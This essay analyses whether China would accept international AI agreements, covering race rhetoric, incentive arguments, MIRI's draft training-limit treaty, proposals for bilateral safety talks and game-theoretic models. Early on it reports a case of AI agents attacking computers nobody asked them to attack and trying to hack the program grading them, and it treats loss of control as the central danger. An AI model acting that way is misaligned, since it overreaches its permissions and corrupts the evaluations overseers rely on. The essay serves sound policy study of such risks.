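# Would China Cooperate on International AI Agreements? How to Judge from Incentives and Evidence

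## The expectation that China would refuse, and the case for examining its incentives

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments to limit how they build or use artificial intelligence, or to help one another manage its dangers. The US and Chinese governments matter most because companies in their countries build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. American companies lead. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that the top Chinese models lagged by several months or more. Many people in Western AI policy assume that China would refuse any agreement that slowed it down, or would join and cheat. Others reply that Chinese leaders have much the same reasons as American ones to fear what AI might do, and that the way to judge their willingness is to examine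 those reasons and China's past actions.

The main danger in the dispute is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the leading US AI company Anthropic, described a minor case involving its competitor OpenAI. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could seize machines across the whole internet. Much of the debate is about AI further in the future, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly every mental task, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

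### Four predictions about China

Someone who says China would refuse may expect it not to negotiate at all, to negotiate but not sign, to sign and then cheat, or to use the talks to slow its rivals while its own companies carry on.

The expectation that China would not negotiate is the vaguest, and people repeat it more often than they argue for it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed it among the objections that the blogger Scott Alexander had collected: "some countries are large, scary, and hard to talk to." Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, challenged anyone who holds this view to say whether China's leader would not take the call, is "beyond reason or incentives", or wants nothing that anyone else has. The expectation can also include the United States. Shortly before a planned meeting of the two countries' presidents in September 2026,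 Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, reported that experts expected neither president to accept a slowdown.

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in June that "China is unlikely to play ball" with a pause in AI development. Goldstein argued that America leads mainly because it has more computing power, and that China means to erase that lead. However, China does sign some international statements on AI. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it signed a declaration in favour of safe and trustworthy AI, which the United States did not sign (Fortune, 2025). But the declaration set out broad principles, so signing it required very little of Beijing.

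Other sceptics accept that China might sign an agreement but expect it to cheat. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), who favour a slowdown, describe their opponents' argument that the United States could never be sure China was slowing down too, and so would have no choice but to race. The usual remedy is verification, which lets each party check that the other is keeping the agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that governments insist on verification because a state that holds back alone may end up at a strategic disadvantage.

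That reasoning applies to any party, not only China. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 report, which Goldstein quotes, that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead. The word "China" does not appear in the report. But in December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he also doubted such an agreement would last.

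Goldstein also suspects that China would stall. China has shown some interest in safeguards, he wrote, but "largely to dull the U.S. edge in the global AI race". He offered no evidence for this motive. Stalling requires negotiating, so anyone who predicts that China would stall can't also predict that it would refuse to negotiate. The two predictions also call for different responses. Inviting China to talks is enough to find out whether it will negotiate, while a negotiator who fears stalling can insist that limits on both sides begin on the same day.

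### The race as an argument against regulation

American officials seldom make any of these predictions outright, and instead talk about a race. In June 2026 Ryan Hass, the host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), played recordings of two cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was the world's AI leader and wanted to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Neither predicted in these remarks what China would do if offered a deal. Hass observed that the administration often uses talk of a race to explain why it limits regulation of AI companies.

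When President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, his adviser David Sacks said that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The argument is that rules slow American developers and therefore give China the lead. Its unstated premise is that China would not accept matching rules or would not comply with them.

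Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how company leaders used the argument well before Sacks did. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on fields such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America must win "the AI War".

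These speakers had money at stake. That is a reason to check their claim, and no reason to think it false; Transformer itself allows that some of them sincerely believe it. (Its main funder has also backed several of the groups that shaped US chip policy, a connection the article discloses.)

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander (2025) disputed a different part of the argument, the claim that rules would slow American developers much. He estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. On his figures, America had ten times China's computing power, so it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that direct costs understate the burden. He noted that lawyers make up about 2.5 percent of Facebook's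 staff but slow the company by far more than that. Krishnan is probably right that delay is a greater burden than fees, although he does not measure it for AI companies. The case for modest rules might hold whatever China did, but the case for a real slowdown would not, because how much ground America lost would depend directly on whether China slowed down too.

### The argument from China's own interests

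The case for expecting cooperation does not rely on Chinese goodwill. It goes in steps:

1. An AI system that escapes human control endangers everyone, whichever country built it.
2. The Communist Party's rule over China is among the things it endangers.
3. Party leaders want to stay in power, whatever else they want.
4. They therefore have a reason of their own not to build such a system, and to keep others from building one.
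5. China cannot stop American companies by itself, so its leaders have a reason to consider an agreement, provided that they can check on the other side.

Grace made an early version of this argument in December 2022. She wrote that the whole world manages not to eat sand because hardly anyone would gain by eating it, although people tend to picture coordination as everyone resisting a constant temptation to cheat. If advanced AI is dangerous enough, building it is like eating sand, and good information may achieve most of what a treaty would. She thought that "all rational governments should be similarly concerned about losing power" to systems whose goals no one can verify. She also argued that if only fear of China keeps Washington from restraining AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. In her simple models, a near-certain disaster removes any reason to race,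 but a smaller risk can leave each side wanting to do whatever the other does, and she did not claim that restraint is always the better choice. She made the case again in Time in 2023, in response to the worry that if a careful laboratory paused, a reckless one in China would shape the future instead.

In *The Hopium Wars*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2024) used the argument against a plan Amodei had endorsed, in which democracies would build AI quickly and deny China the chips to keep up. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because he thought people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that both sides would lose if either built it. He proposed starting with national safety standards, without a treaty. Countries already set such standards for medicines and aircraft out of self-interest and compare them afterwards. Tegmark expected the United States and China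 to do the same for AI. Each would forbid its own companies to release AI they could not control, and both would then have reason to press the rest of the world to follow. He told CNBC (2024) that China would have an incentive not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist".

As evidence, he recalled that Elon Musk had warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence, not the Party, would end up controlling China, and that Beijing issued rules on generative AI within a month. The story is second-hand, and the warning probably did not lead to the rules, since a month is a short time to write a national regulation.

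*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing lead a coalition of countries that would cap the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe systems. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Its plan is built around verification because it assumes that the parties distrust each other. The campaign group PauseAI, which Alexander quotes, goes further and predicts that an enforceable treaty "should be something that China will want to see as well". Choussat and Khoja more carefully forecast that China would have a strong incentive to agree if AI were causing severe instability and the United States slowed down at home and offered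 mutual inspections. They infer this from the risks to both countries, not from anything Chinese officials have said.

But incentives only influence people who believe in them. Alexander himself thinks that the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence", where recursive self-improvement means using AI to build ever better AI. He reasons that if they did, they would not be so relaxed about trailing America by a year or two. Chan likewise told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to reach AGI. Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to race towards it, but they also have little reason to give anything up in a treaty to prevent it.

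Krishnan warns against treating this disbelief as evidence for or against Chinese cooperation. He calls it "an unstable parameter" because the Party has a record of moving capital very fast once it sees a strategic opening, and what it says is not always what it is working on. Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, also says he believes in superintelligence. If Beijing came to share Liang's view, it would begin to fear losing control of superintelligence and, at the same time, be tempted to build it first.

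Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China doubts that this fear would prevail. She told CNBC that past predictions that the internet would threaten Party rule "all proved to be false", and she expects China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what it may do inside the country. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the internet threatened the Party through what it let citizens say and organise, which censors could deal with. Censorship is no help against a system that its own makers cannot stop. Still, Party leaders may well have drawn the same lesson from the internet as Schaefer. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, add that control has never been the only aim. Control and growth have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017, and the balance has shifted with leaders' views of how strong China's technology and economy are.

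The incentives argument shows that China has a motive to cooperate, but not how strong that motive is. The sceptics' argument has a similar gap. They point to China's wish to catch up, which is also real, but seldom ask what would outweigh it.

### How an expectation of refusal can bring refusal about

Expecting China to refuse could make refusal more likely, because governments act on what they expect of each other. Tegmark argued that if the West races because it thinks China will, that "virtually guarantees" that China races as well. Baker and colleagues saw signs of this in lawmaking, where American and Chinese legislators both appear to have retreated from stricter AI safety proposals for fear of falling behind the other country. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Transformer drew on, warns that the story of a race to decisive advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

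The expectation can also weaken the people in China who would argue for an agreement. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant remarked that the line made life very hard for those in China calling for safety guardrails, though this is only one remark at one meeting. Alexander believes that American seriousness about safety might, conversely, give such people more room. Making an offer is also politically risky in the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders discussed cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

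Export controls, mainly US legal limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, make the problem harder. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic argued again in May 2026 that democracies must stay ahead. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accused the company of ignoring evidence against its view of China.

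In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments on the pace of AI "to the extent this is possible", but he also wanted Washington to sell China no powerful chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but meanwhile seeks to widen the American lead. Xiang and Goldstein each suspect the other's country of talking about safety in order to slow its rival down.

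The controls may be justified despite that drawback. If China would race or cheat whatever America did, withholding chips is prudent and the expectation of refusal is correct. Self-reinforcing mistrust would explain why no agreement exists, but it would not show that China would accept one if the mistrust eased.

### The order of the questions

Whether China would cooperate depends on what it is asked to do. An emergency line between two governments requires little of either, while a ceiling on the computing power used to build an AI system could require a large sacrifice, so China's willingness can't be judged until the terms are specified. Once they are, one can work out whether China would gain by keeping them, given what it expects the United States to do. The decision also depends on how China's leaders see those gains, so it matters who decides in Beijing and what they believe about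 AI. The evidence lies in the rules they impose on Chinese companies, their public statements and votes, their behaviour in talks with Washington, and their record under earlier treaties. Verification matters too, since a government that wants a deal may still refuse one that it cannot check. The same questions apply to the United States, because either side can make an agreement fail.

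## Specify the agreement and what it would cost China

In September 2026 China agreed to set up a channel with the United States for handling AI incidents. But it might well refuse a treaty that let American inspectors stop a Chinese company from training a model. People who expect China to cooperate and people who expect it to refuse may have different agreements in mind.

China would weigh the agreement's drawbacks, including what it would have to stop doing and what it would have to reveal, against the dangers it would avoid and anything else it would gain. Beijing can sign without much checking if China would come out ahead even when the United States secretly broke its promises. Otherwise, Beijing will want verification first, which obliges both countries to reveal more.

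The table compares six kinds of agreement on these points, ordered roughly by how much China would have to give up. The entries are judgements based on the likely terms, not Beijing's stated positions.

| Agreement | What China would give up | What it would gain | What it would have to reveal | Would it still benefit if the United States cheated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Almost nothing | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | That an accident has happened, and perhaps why | Mostly. American silence would leave China about where it was before |
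| Human control over nuclear and other military decisions | Some speed and automation in its forces | Less risk that a machine's error starts a war | Little, unless the two sides agree to inspections | Yes for nuclear launch. Less clearly for other weapons, where automation might win battles |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | Little if it only shares advice, much if it must stop publishing powerful models | Protection from terrorists and criminals | Threats it has found and gaps in its defences | Partly. Attackers could still use American models |
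| Common or parallel safety testing | Money, and time if a failed test delays a release | Safer models at home and better testing methods | Its methods, and perhaps what its models can do | Yes, for tests it would want to run anyway |
| Standing international body | Some control over its own rules | A say in other countries' rules, and possibly chips | Anything from written reports to the inside of its data centres | Only if membership costs little |
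| Verified training limit | New frontier models and much AI and chip research | Protection from a runaway American system, and an end to America's growing lead | Where its chips are, how it trains models and what its researchers do | No. A secret American project could overtake China and endanger it too |

### From a contact line to an international body

China would give up little by joining an incident channel, because the channel would not oblige either side to stop anything. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping the channel voluntary, limiting it to technical information, and having officials use it routinely so that it works in an emergency. The September agreement left most of this open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each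 side would tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, wrote that China's one-page statement also gave little detail. These details determine how much China would reveal about its AI systems. A warning that a system has escaped may reveal only that its developer lost control, while an explanation of how it escaped could reveal how the system works.

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons also requires little sacrifice, because neither country wants a computer to start a nuclear war. President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both affirmed the principle in 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) observes that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and how to announce the principle.

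China gives up more as an agreement covers more weapons. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to require human involvement in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. If a general only has to approve an operation, software could still choose the targets. An article from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours extending human control to other strategic weapons but calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic".

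The third kind of agreement began as an American idea. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Bessent spoke of a protocol on "best practices" for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. China would give up little by exchanging advice. But nearly all Chinese models are open, so anyone, including non-state actors, can download them and remove their safeguards without the developer's knowledge. Chinese companies publish models this way to spread them at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. Washington would also be poorly placed to apply that pressure, since its own AI Action Plan encourages American companies to publish open models.

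China's main concern about shared safety testing would be disclosure. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials recommend safety talks partly to gain insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That recommendation is public, so Chinese officials can see it too. The danger depends on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses four areas of safety research separately, on the view that working with a rival is riskier in some than in others.

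A standing body could be a discussion forum or an inspectorate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would share the technology's benefits and monitor each country's safety rules, and only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips.

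That incentive may be weaker for China than it was in 2024. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He also thought they were many years behind, so chips better than the H200 might still tempt them. Meanwhile, China has launched its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It would give up less by joining a body it helped design than by submitting to an American-led one.

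### What MIRI's draft would demand

The most detailed proposal for a training limit is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council, and nothing could pass without both. China would therefore have an equal say even though its companies are behind American ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a halt without China would achieve little.

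The draft measures training in FLOP, the individual calculations that a computer performs. Its main rules depend on the size of the training run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

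A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low enough to rule out training R1, DeepSeek's well-known model of early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. American companies would have to cut back further, because they have trained with far more computing power. The draft itself lists giving up the American lead among its drawbacks.

That would be a large gain for China, but other terms would work against its interests. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. For similar reasons, it restricts work on better AI chips and better ways to make them. China would have to stop trying to catch up in chips while it was still behind. It could buy foreign chips more easily than now,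 since the draft presumes approval for sales between members. But each sale of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent, so Washington could veto it. China would gain access to chips but remain dependent on foreign suppliers, and it is already spending heavily to become self-sufficient.

China would also have to reveal a great deal. Within 120 days it would have to declare the location, quantity and serial numbers of chips in every group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. It would update the declaration every 90 days. For a run that needed approval, the developer would show inspectors all its code and data. American officials could interview Chinese AI researchers, with Chinese officials present, and place auditors in some organisations. Members would have to offer asylum to people who reported violations. The draft allows more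 limited physical access to sensitive sites, but a government that guards information as closely as China's would still find these terms hard to accept. An American administration might object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors in its companies' data centres.

Enforcement is harder still. If one country suspected a secret project, it could ask for a short-notice inspection, but the Council would have to agree unanimously, so China and the United States could each block an inspection of their own sites. The draft also lets any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project sabotage or attack the project's computers as a last resort, and the other members promise not to retaliate. In effect, China and the United States would each consent in advance to the other striking its data centres. The Council would review each strike afterwards, but because it must agree unanimously, the country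 that carried out the strike could apparently block any finding against itself.

A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work. Taiwan is another problem, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

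They don't expect anyone to sign all this at once. They sketch six stages, as an illustration and not a recommendation:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Officials set up secure channels, give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
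3. The governments negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it, with the safeguards they have found.

China has already accepted parts of the early stages, such as an incident channel. But it would have to give up much more in the fourth stage than in the second, so agreement to the first steps is only weak evidence that it would agree to the later ones. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither country was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Their proposal depends on leaders changing their minds about the danger, which might make terms that now look extreme seem acceptable.

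### Safety without a bargain

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes an approach that the two governments could take without changing their current views. Each country would adopt safeguards at home because it thought its own security required them, whatever the other did. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) considers binding agreements "with real teeth" probably impossible for now and treats any that emerge as a bonus.

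The two governments would still talk. American experts might explain how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control, and Chinese officials could describe their system for registering and testing models. These exchanges are risky because learning to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning to build it. Sheehan would judge each technique by how much safer and how much more capable it makes a model. If it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it.

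The talks would also let each side see what the other was doing. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win. He does not ask Americans to believe Chinese assurances, since experts who question their counterparts at length can often tell whether those people have thought seriously about a risk, which helps predict what they will do. But Sheehan concedes that a government may understand a danger and still fail to act on it. A well-informed delegation may also know little about what companies at home are doing.

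This approach largely avoids the problem of cheating, since neither side promises anything in return for the other's restraint. China would keep whatever benefit its own safeguards brought. For the same reason, the approach can deliver only the safeguards each government already wants. If Beijing or Washington decided to build a dangerous model to get ahead, the arrangement would not stop it. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

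He also insists that China must not trade safety measures for looser export controls, because a government that adopted safeguards only as a concession would apply them half-heartedly. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and don't think the talks should even aim for shared norms yet. They contrast this with the position of Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants the talks to produce limits on both countries' AI. Keeping chips out of the talks simplifies them, but it also rules out the concession that might do most to persuade China to accept burdensome terms.

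### A Chinese case for narrow cooperation

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, likewise thinks that the two countries can cooperate on safety without trusting each other. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, May 2026) describes AI safety as one of the few subjects on which meaningful cooperation is still possible. A paper that Tsinghua CISS published the same month warned that sweeping frameworks might be unrealistic and recommended starting with specific problems that clearly threaten both countries. Its Cold War precedents include arms control treaties as well as hotlines, so a narrow start could still lead to broader agreements.

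In September, Xiao (2026) set out an agenda in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She sees the clearest opening in stopping terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The governments could name kinds of infrastructure that need protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical working group to bring the two countries' testing and incident reporting closer together. She also suggests work on jobs, education and the protection of children, which may be the easiest place to show goodwill.

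For emergencies, Xiao would start by naming contact points in the relevant agencies. Most people who understand frontier AI work in companies and universities, while officials have the authority to act in a crisis, and neither government has yet connected the two groups well. Her main worry is that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone established the facts.

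Some of these measures go further than Sheehan's. A list of forbidden cyber operations would require each country to give up something it might want to do, and a secret violation would be hard to trace. But nothing on Xiao's agenda would cap the size of a model or let foreign inspectors into a data centre. Xiao is an academic and does not speak for the government, which she notes has not published its own agenda. Her proposals are better evidence of what Chinese specialists consider feasible than of what Xi would sign.

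They also come with a request to Washington to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The Trump administration instead tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Bessent, Xi agreed to the pledge on military AI anyway, perhaps because it required so little of him.

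## Work out when restraint pays

A training limit would be a much bigger commitment than that pledge, because each country would give up a chance to get ahead and depend on the other to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a government would accept such a limit out of self-interest alone. A simple model needs only two countries, two choices and five numbers.

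### A race between two countries

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, neither gains nor loses, so each has a payoff of 0. If one races alone and keeps control of what it builds, it gains A and the other country loses B. But with probability p it loses control, and each country loses C in the catastrophe. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is q.

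It makes sense to set q higher than p, because two racers have less time for safety than one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. A race could also start a war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if a superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces, that rival would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. The model's catastrophe can include such a war.

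To find a country's expected payoff, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

- **Racing alone:** (1 − p)A − pC
- **Holding back while the other races:** −(1 − p)B − pC
- **Both racing:** −qC
- **Both holding back:** 0

The formula for a two-sided race is short because it assumes that the countries are evenly matched and that A equals B. If both are 20, for example, each country is as likely to gain 20 as to lose 20. These cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe.

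Racing alone is better than mutual restraint when (1 − p)A is greater than pC, or equivalently when p is less than A/(A + C). If A and B are both 20 and C is 100, so that catastrophe is five times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 20/120, or 16.7 percent.

The threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar model. Its threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In the model, the threshold reaches 50 percent only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good.

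### How the level of risk changes the choice

With A and B at 20 and C at 100, different values of p and q produce quite different situations.

| p | q | Racing alone | Holding back against a racer | Both racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14 | −24 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 40% | −16 | −44 | −40 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | 50% | −16 | −44 | −50 | Restraint is always best |

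At the lowest level of risk, China does better by racing, whatever the United States does. If the United States holds back, racing gives China a payoff of 14 instead of 0. If the United States races, racing gives China −10 instead of −24. The same is true for the United States, so both race and get −10, although both would get 0 by holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each side would gain by breaking it.

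At 30 and 40 percent, racing against a country that holds back would score −16, so neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. But if one side expects the other to race, it will race too, since racing would score −40 and holding back −44. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will stay at their posts. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

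If p stays at 30 percent and q rises above 44 percent, say to 50, a two-sided race becomes so dangerous that a country should hold back even when its rival does not. The rival can still destroy both countries, but joining the race would make that more likely.

(A fourth pattern appears if one racer is fairly safe and two are not. At p = 5 percent and q = 30 percent, each country wants to race only if the other holds back. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not give way.)

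Many writers assume that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any country that pauses alone becomes less secure by this measure, so every country races. The formula leaves out catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while losing control of AI lies in the future. That may well describe a government that doesn't believe it could lose control of AI, but it can't show how a government that does believe this would act.

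Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. In their version of the racing view, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They argue that a race carries several dangers, including misuse and nuclear instability as well as loss of control, and cut the payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to 1. A country still does better by racing, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on their further argument that the winner might gain much less than it hopes. A small lead might not be enough to dominate a rival, and the rival could steal the winning model or sabotage the data centre. In the two-country model, a smaller gain from winning means a smaller A, and so a lower threshold.

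Katzke and Futerman reach the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, by a different argument. They accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, so anyone who accepts the premise should also fear the race. They go too far when they say that a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. A 5 percent probability isn't negligible, but in the table it still leaves the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

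### How much trust restraint requires

In the stag hunt, China can do better by holding back even if it isn't certain that the United States will too. Let r be the probability that the United States holds back. China's expected payoff is then −44(1 − r) if it holds back and −16r − 40(1 − r) if it races, so holding back is better when r is above 20 percent.

That figure is low because the example treats defeat as a moderate loss. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival above everything, which makes domination by a rival as bad as catastrophe. If B rises from 20 to 100 while A stays at 20, holding back against a racer yields −100 and a two-sided race yields −64, so China would have to be about 69 percent sure of American restraint. The threshold for racing alone does not change, because it does not depend on B. Fear of losing therefore means China needs more confidence that the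 United States will comply, but it does not make breaking an agreement more attractive. If falling behind would be intolerable, as sceptics warn, that is a good reason to want verification but a poor reason to think agreement is impossible.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of what happens when trust is missing. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if they don't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, with results just as bad for them. They will build it, accepting a danger to all of humanity to avoid what they see as a greater one to their country. If they believed China would not build it, they would have no reason to take the 10 percent risk.

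The political scientist Robert Jervis described a more general form of this problem, the security dilemma, in 1978. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) summarises it as a situation in which what one country does to protect itself threatens others, especially when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The problem is acute in AI because a large training run looks much the same from outside whether its purpose is medicine or war.

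*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is about competing companies, but its conditions for cooperation also fit the two countries. Cooperation is more likely when the parties trust each other and share large gains from cooperating. It also helps if a party loses little when a rival fails to reciprocate (a small B), gains little by exploiting a cautious rival (a small A), and suffers badly if nobody cooperates (a large qC).

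Governments can change some of these numbers. In the model, mutual restraint is worth 0, but an agreement could include trade, chips or a share in the benefits of safe AI. At p = 5 percent, racing alone is worth 14. If an agreement gave each country benefits worth 15, and a country that cheated lost them, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back if the other does too. This works only if the other side detects the cheating early enough to withhold the benefits.

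### When one country is ahead

The United States leads China in AI. Suppose the leader is sure to win a two-sided race, and again take p = 5 percent and q = 10 percent. The leader now gets 0.9 × 20 − 10, or +8, from a two-sided race, and the trailing country gets −28. The leader therefore prefers even a two-sided race to mutual restraint. At this level of risk, the United States has more reason than China to refuse an agreement.

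With these numbers, the leader prefers racing to mutual restraint if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 78 percent. Restraint becomes more attractive as the danger, q, rises, and above 16.7 percent even a leader sure of winning prefers mutual restraint.

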